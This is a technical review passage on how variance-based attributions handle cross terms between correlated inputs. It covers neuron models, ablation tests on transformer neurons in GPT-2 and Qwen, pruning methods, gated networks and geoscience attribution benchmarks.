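A regression uses the whole range of the data, so it doesn't depend on the slope at one point. But when inputs are correlated, an interaction can appear in the regression as separate effects of single inputs. *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (Safaai and Sabatini, 2026) examines this error in models of biological neurons. Neuroscientists often use a weighted sum of a neuron's inputs to predict whether the neuron fires, and these predictions can be accurate. Safaai and Sabatini asked whether accurate predictions show that the neuron adds up its inputs.

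They simulated an output that depended only on the product of two inputs' deviations from their means, with no separate effect of either input. They then fitted a model without products and measured its first-order attribution, the fraction of the available information about the output that it captured. With independent inputs, this fraction is zero. With a correlation of 0.9, it depended heavily on the shape of the inputs' distribution:

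| Distribution of the inputs | First-order attribution at a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Normal or uniform | about 0 |
| Lognormal | 0.42 |
| Exponential | 0.56 |
| Binary (0 or 1) | 0.84 |

The cause is skewness, which can be calculated exactly for binary inputs. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the deviations of two inputs that each equal 1 with probability p. Because x₁² = x₁ for an input that is 0 or 1, the covariance between the product and the first input is

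Cov(δ₁δ₂, δ₁) = E[δ₁²δ₂] = (1 − 2p)Cov(x₁, x₂)

If the inputs are rarely 1, as in recordings of neurons that seldom fire, 1 − 2p is close to 1, and the covariance of δ₁δ₂ with each input is almost as large as the covariance between the inputs. When p is 0.1 and the correlation is 0.9, a linear regression on x₁ and x₂ explains 92% of the variance of δ₁δ₂. For jointly normal inputs, E[δ₁²δ₂] is zero, so the regression explains none of that variance.

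The interaction is still detectable. In the simulations, a model that included the product always predicted new data better than one without it. Safaai and Sabatini also propose keeping the response to each combination of inputs fixed while changing how often the combinations occur. In one example, an output that depended only on an interaction had a first-order attribution of 0.86 when some combinations were rare and 0 when all were equally common. A truly additive response looked additive both times. The first-order attribution can also be too low, as it was when the data rarely included the combination that produced a strong response.

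Safaai and Sabatini applied this check to recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, using small groups of neurons chosen because an additive model predicted them well. About half of the groups that looked additive no longer did when every combination of inputs counted equally. They caution that this fraction does not estimate how common interactions are in the hippocampus. Equal weighting is also a severe test, because it gives combinations that almost never occur as much influence as the most common ones.

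## What tests on trained neural networks show

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a feedforward neuron adds up weighted signals from earlier parts of the network, then passes the sum through a curved function. The sum is linear in those signals, so its variance splits exactly into own terms and cross terms. Researchers can therefore test variance shares on this sum without the errors of a linear approximation. Most have measured only the own terms.

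### Mean ablation of a neuron's inputs

Knittel and Pfister treat each earlier neuron and each dimension of the attention outputs as a separate component. The attention outputs carry information between words. Component s contributes gₛcₛ to the sum, where cₛ is its activation and gₛ is the alignment between its output and the neuron's weights. Its score is the variance of this contribution, gₛ²Var(cₛ), and excludes covariances with other components.

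Tests of the score covered every feedforward neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and in Qwen2.5-0.5B (490 million). For each neuron, the test kept the highest-scoring components and the embeddings, which represent the current word and, in GPT-2, its position. It replaced all other components with their means and compared the resulting sum with the actual one. The means and variances came from one part of a varied text collection, and the test cases from another.

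One measure of fidelity was the correlation between the two sums. The other was AUROC, the probability that the altered sum is higher in a case where the neuron is clearly active than in one where it is not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

With 10% of the components kept, both measures were high in all five models. With 5%, AUROC was still above 0.9 in most layers. Keeping even 1% was enough in the first layer, because its neurons depend mainly on the embeddings. Fidelity varied more between layers in Qwen, where it was lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

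Knittel and Pfister also ranked components by each factor of the score separately, testing the middle layer of each model. Alignment alone did almost as well as the full score in three of the GPT-2 models, but noticeably worse in GPT-2 M and Qwen. Variance alone did much worse in every model. Random selection gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86 with 25% of the components kept. These comparisons support ranking components by the own term rather than by either of its factors alone, but none of the rankings used covariances.

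A further test altered all neurons in all layers at once, so that errors accumulated through the network. Removing the lowest-scoring 25% of connections barely changed perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, while removing a random 25% clearly raised it. As fewer components were kept, perplexity rose faster and the score lost its advantage over variance alone. This happened with between 10% and 5% of components kept for the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% for the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% for Qwen.

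Even a small percentage can be a large number of components. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL has about 378,000 components upstream, so 10% of them is about 38,000.

### The error from removing a set

Removing a set A of components changes the sum by the total of gₛ(cₛ − μₛ) over the set, where μₛ is the mean of cₛ. The variance of this error is the group total for A:

g_AᵀΣ_AA g_A

Adding up the removed components' scores leaves out the cross terms between them. (In a transformer, the network also divides the sum by a scale that varies between cases, so the formula applies to the activations after this division.)

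The missing covariance terms could be large. Keeping 10% of the components in the GPT-2 XL example removes about 340,000, which form 58 billion pairs. If the removed components had equal variance terms, an average correlation of only 0.000003 between their contributions would double the error variance. Positive and negative correlations probably largely cancel, but small individual variance terms do not guarantee a small error.

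High fidelity in the experiment therefore provides some evidence about the cross terms, because the test removes the whole set at once. However, correlation and AUROC can both be high when the removed components contribute a lot but vary together with the kept ones. In the running example, y = 2x₁ + x₂, we can replace x₂ by its mean and correlate the result with y:

| Correlation ρ between the inputs | Own term of x₂ | Correlation between y and the altered output |
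|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, fidelity is perfect although x₂ supplies a third of every deviation in y.

Cross terms between kept and removed components can also be large when the error is small. If the removed set's variance is 1% of the kept set's, these cross terms can still be as large as 20% of the kept set's variance. The test leaves the cross terms among the kept components in place, so it provides no evidence about how to divide those terms.

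### Cross terms in pruning

Researchers who prune networks, removing parts so that they take less computation to run, face the same error. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) ranks neurons by the variance of their activations and replaces the lowest-ranked ones with their means. It argues that this gives the smallest error, but the argument considers one neuron at a time. Suppose we must remove two of three contributions with variances of 1, 1 and 1.2, where the first two are identical and uncorrelated with the third. Ranking by variance removes the first two, which gives an error variance of 4, while removing one of them and the third gives only 2.2.

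*Subspace Node Pruning* (2024) acknowledges that scores for single units exclude cross terms, and transforms each layer to remove shared importance before pruning. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, instead keep the cross terms in the calculation. For units i and j with activations yᵢ and yⱼ and output weights wᵢ and wⱼ, they compute

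Qᵢⱼ = (wᵢ · wⱼ) E[yᵢyⱼ]

The error from removing a set of units is the sum of Qᵢⱼ over all pairs of its members, including i = j. The algorithm removes one unit at a time, always choosing the one that adds the least error. The added error is the unit's own term plus its whole cross term with each unit already removed. The pruned models were competitive with those from other pruning methods.

Xu and colleagues argue that the cross terms matter in large language models because weight vectors are rarely orthogonal and the activations are correlated. This is a good reason to expect cross terms, but it does not show how much they contribute to a neuron's variance. Q also describes a whole layer's output rather than one neuron's input.

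Another difference is that Xu and colleagues set removed units to zero, so they use average products instead of covariances. For example, two uncorrelated activations, each with mean 1 and variance 1, have an average product of 1 although their covariance is zero. If their output weights are identical, the off-diagonal entries account for a third of the error from setting both activations to zero, but none of the error from replacing both with their means.

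Agarwalla and Lin (2026), in *TopK-Guided*, speed up language models by ranking each activation separately and skipping the lowest-ranked ones. Before ranking, their method rotates the network's internal coordinates using a singular value decomposition. Such a rotation can make the columns of a weight matrix orthogonal, which removes the cross terms for that matrix even if the activations remain correlated. Their experiments do not isolate the rotation's effect, because the baseline without it also selects activations differently.

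An older experiment on small networks shows how omitting cross terms affects the total. *Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) trains networks with one or two hidden layers on y = x³ and passes uncertainty in x through them. The output's standard deviation closely follows the first-order Taylor value when the calculation uses full covariance matrices for the hidden units, but not when it uses only their variances. Because each network has a single input, the deviations of any two active hidden units have, to first order, a correlation of +1 or −1, as the errors of the ten resistors did.

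### Training gates against the full variance

MohammadZadeh Eivaghi and Aliyari Shoorehdeli include the covariances during training. They multiply each input xᵢ by a gate αᵢ between 0 and 1 before it enters the network. The training loss includes both the prediction error and the squared difference between the output's variance and the linearised variance, which uses αᵢgᵢ in place of each sensitivity gᵢ.

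The tests used eleven simulated systems whose output depends on past values of an input signal u and of the output itself. Each network received the last ten values of both, so it had 20 gates. Training used 16,000 cases and testing used 10,000, and the results are averages over 100 networks per system. The two comparison methods were a drop-in layer, which learns the gates as ordinary weights, and stochastic gates, which add randomness during training. In each cell of the table, the first number is the mean squared error and the second is the sum of the absolute gate values.

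| System | Drop-in layer | Stochastic gates | Variance-guided gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001; 7.5 | 0.0001; 7 | 0.0001; 5.9 |
| 2 | 0.0005; 6.9 | 0.0006; 9.7 | 0.0005; 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.0008; 4 | 0.0007; 6 | 0.0001; 4 |
| 4 | 0.001; 7 | 0.001; 13.1 | 0.001; 4.95 |
| 5 | 0.001; 4.8 | 0.001; 6.9 | 0.001; 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.001; 4.1 | 0.001; 5.5 | 0.002; 3 |
| 7 | 0.001; 3 | 0.002; 8.1 | 0.001; 3.95 |
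| 8 | 0.007; 13.1 | 0.007; 2.5 | 0.007; 4.8 |
| 9 | 0.005; 2.6 | 0.006; 13.5 | 0.006; 3.02 |
| 10 | 0.005; 3.9 | 0.004; 9.3 | 0.005; 3.1 |
| 11 | 0.004; 3.9 | 0.004; 9.3 | 0.003; 4.8 |

The methods have similar errors on most systems. The variance-guided gates have the smallest average sum, 4.2, compared with 5.5 for the drop-in layer and 8.3 for stochastic gates. On a laboratory process that controls a fluid's pH, the error is 0.001 with variance-guided gates, 0.003 with stochastic gates and 0.008 with the drop-in layer.

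These results show that the method predicts well with few inputs, but they do not test whether it divides the variance correctly. The penalty uses only the total variance, which is the same under every rule for dividing the cross terms. The penalty also depends only on the products αᵢgᵢ. Halving a gate and doubling the first-layer weights attached to it changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so the size of a gate has no fixed relation to its input's share of the variance.

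The first system illustrates this:

yₜ = sin(yₜ₋₁) + 0.01yₜ₋₂ + uₜ₋₄ + uₜ₋₁² + uₜ₋₂uₜ₋₃

The network uses six inputs, and its gates add up to 5.9. If the gates of the unused inputs are zero, the gate for yₜ₋₂ must be at least 0.9, but the own term of yₜ₋₂ is 0.01% of the variance of y. The gates therefore seem to mark which inputs the network uses, not how much variance they contribute. A real test would calculate the shares from the known equations under each rule and compare them with the learned scores.

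### Correlated inputs with known contributions

In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) compare attributions with known contributions. Their inputs imitate sea surface temperatures at 460 points on a map. They estimated the correlations between points from real data, then strengthened them in steps to get nine versions of the inputs. The target is a sum of one piecewise-linear function per point, so they know exactly how much each point contributes to any output.

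For each version, they trained ten networks on each of four dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cases, for 360 networks in total. They then explained individual predictions with gradient times input and SHAP, and measured how well these explanations correlated with the true contributions across the map.

With 1,000 training cases, stronger correlation between the inputs did not lower the explanations' average agreement with the true contributions, and at first raised it. But agreement varied considerably more, so some explanations were much worse than others. With a million training cases, agreement was high at every level of correlation.

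The spread could arise because the explanation methods fail on correlated inputs, or because the networks differ. Krell and colleagues favour the second cause. They checked whether the output changed more when they replaced inputs that had larger attributions, and this relationship did not seem to weaken as the correlations grew. Networks trained on the same task had apparently learned to use different points from the same neighbourhood, much as a network can use either of two identical thermometers.

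Adding up the attributions within 2 × 2 blocks of neighbouring points brought them substantially closer to the true values, which supports reporting totals for groups of correlated inputs. Applying SHAP to whole blocks gave nearly the same results as adding up the SHAP values for single points. Krell and colleagues take this as evidence that correlation did not distort SHAP. The evidence is weak, because when a function is a sum of terms that each depend on one input, the two methods give equal results with a fixed baseline, however correlated the inputs are.

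The experiment by Krell and colleagues does not measure cross terms, because contributions to a single prediction add up. Across many predictions, the contributions of correlated points do have covariances. Krell and colleagues know the functions and the input distribution, so their benchmark could also provide exact own terms and cross terms for testing variance shares.

### Accurate forecasts with inaccurate gradients

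All gradient-based variance shares also depend on the network having learned the right sensitivities. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested this on the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. They trained a network to forecast the system's three variables a short time ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. The researchers could also calculate the true sensitivities directly from the known equations.

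Three references were derived from the equations. The first is the sensitivities themselves, which corresponds to saliency. The second is the sensitivities multiplied by the input values, which corresponds to gradient times input. The third is the sensitivities averaged along a path from a baseline state, which corresponds to methods such as SHAP. With one exception, an explanation method's magnitudes had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Each input's own term in the variance formula needs the sensitivity itself, so gradient times input would be a poor substitute there.

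The network's sensitivities were least accurate in the stable regions of the system, where its forecasts were best. Small errors do not grow quickly there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong sensitivities. Near the unstable centre, the forecasts were worse but the sensitivities were closer to the true ones. Accurate forecasts are therefore not enough to justify variance shares. An own term squares the sensitivity, so a sensitivity that is 20% too high makes the own term 44% too high.

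In their review of earlier work, Higgs and colleagues conclude that the effect of correlated inputs on attributions in realistic Earth system models has not been quantified. They did not calculate variance shares or cross terms themselves.

### How to measure the cross terms

None of these experiments gives the cross terms' net share of a single neuron's variance. Calculating it does not require billions of covariances. The total variance and the sum of the own terms are enough:

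cross-term fraction = 1 − (sum of own terms) / Var(sum)

This is the remainder after dividing the own terms by the full variance. For a transformer neuron, Knittel and Pfister's scores supply nearly all the own terms. An analyst would add the own terms of the embeddings and biases, record the neuron's sum before the curved function is applied, over many cases, and compute the variance of that sum. The same calculation on a removed set, using the variance of the error, would show how much of the error the set's scores miss.

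Large positive and negative cross terms could cancel and leave a net fraction near zero. To check for this, the analyst can add up the contributions within each layer and compute the covariances between these totals. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, each with an attention part and a feedforward part, so the covariance table would have at most 96 rows and columns.

The fraction also depends on how the analyst defines the components. Within an attention head, one can rotate the dimensions and reverse the rotation in the output weights without changing the model's output. The rotation changes the dimensions' own terms but not their combined variance. Treating each head's contribution as one component avoids this problem.

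Random selection offers an indirect estimate. If a random fraction q of many small components stays and the rest become constant, the kept part contains about q of the own terms but only about q² of the cross terms. Writing o for the sum of own terms divided by the total variance, the squared correlation between the altered and actual sums is then about

q / [o + q(1 − o)]

The following table applies this to q = 25%. The last column assumes normally distributed sums and a neuron that is active in 5% of cases.

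| Cross-term fraction | Correlation with the actual sum | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −100% | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Knittel and Pfister's range for random selection, 0.7 to 0.86, fits all three rows, so it does not even show whether the cross terms are positive or negative overall.
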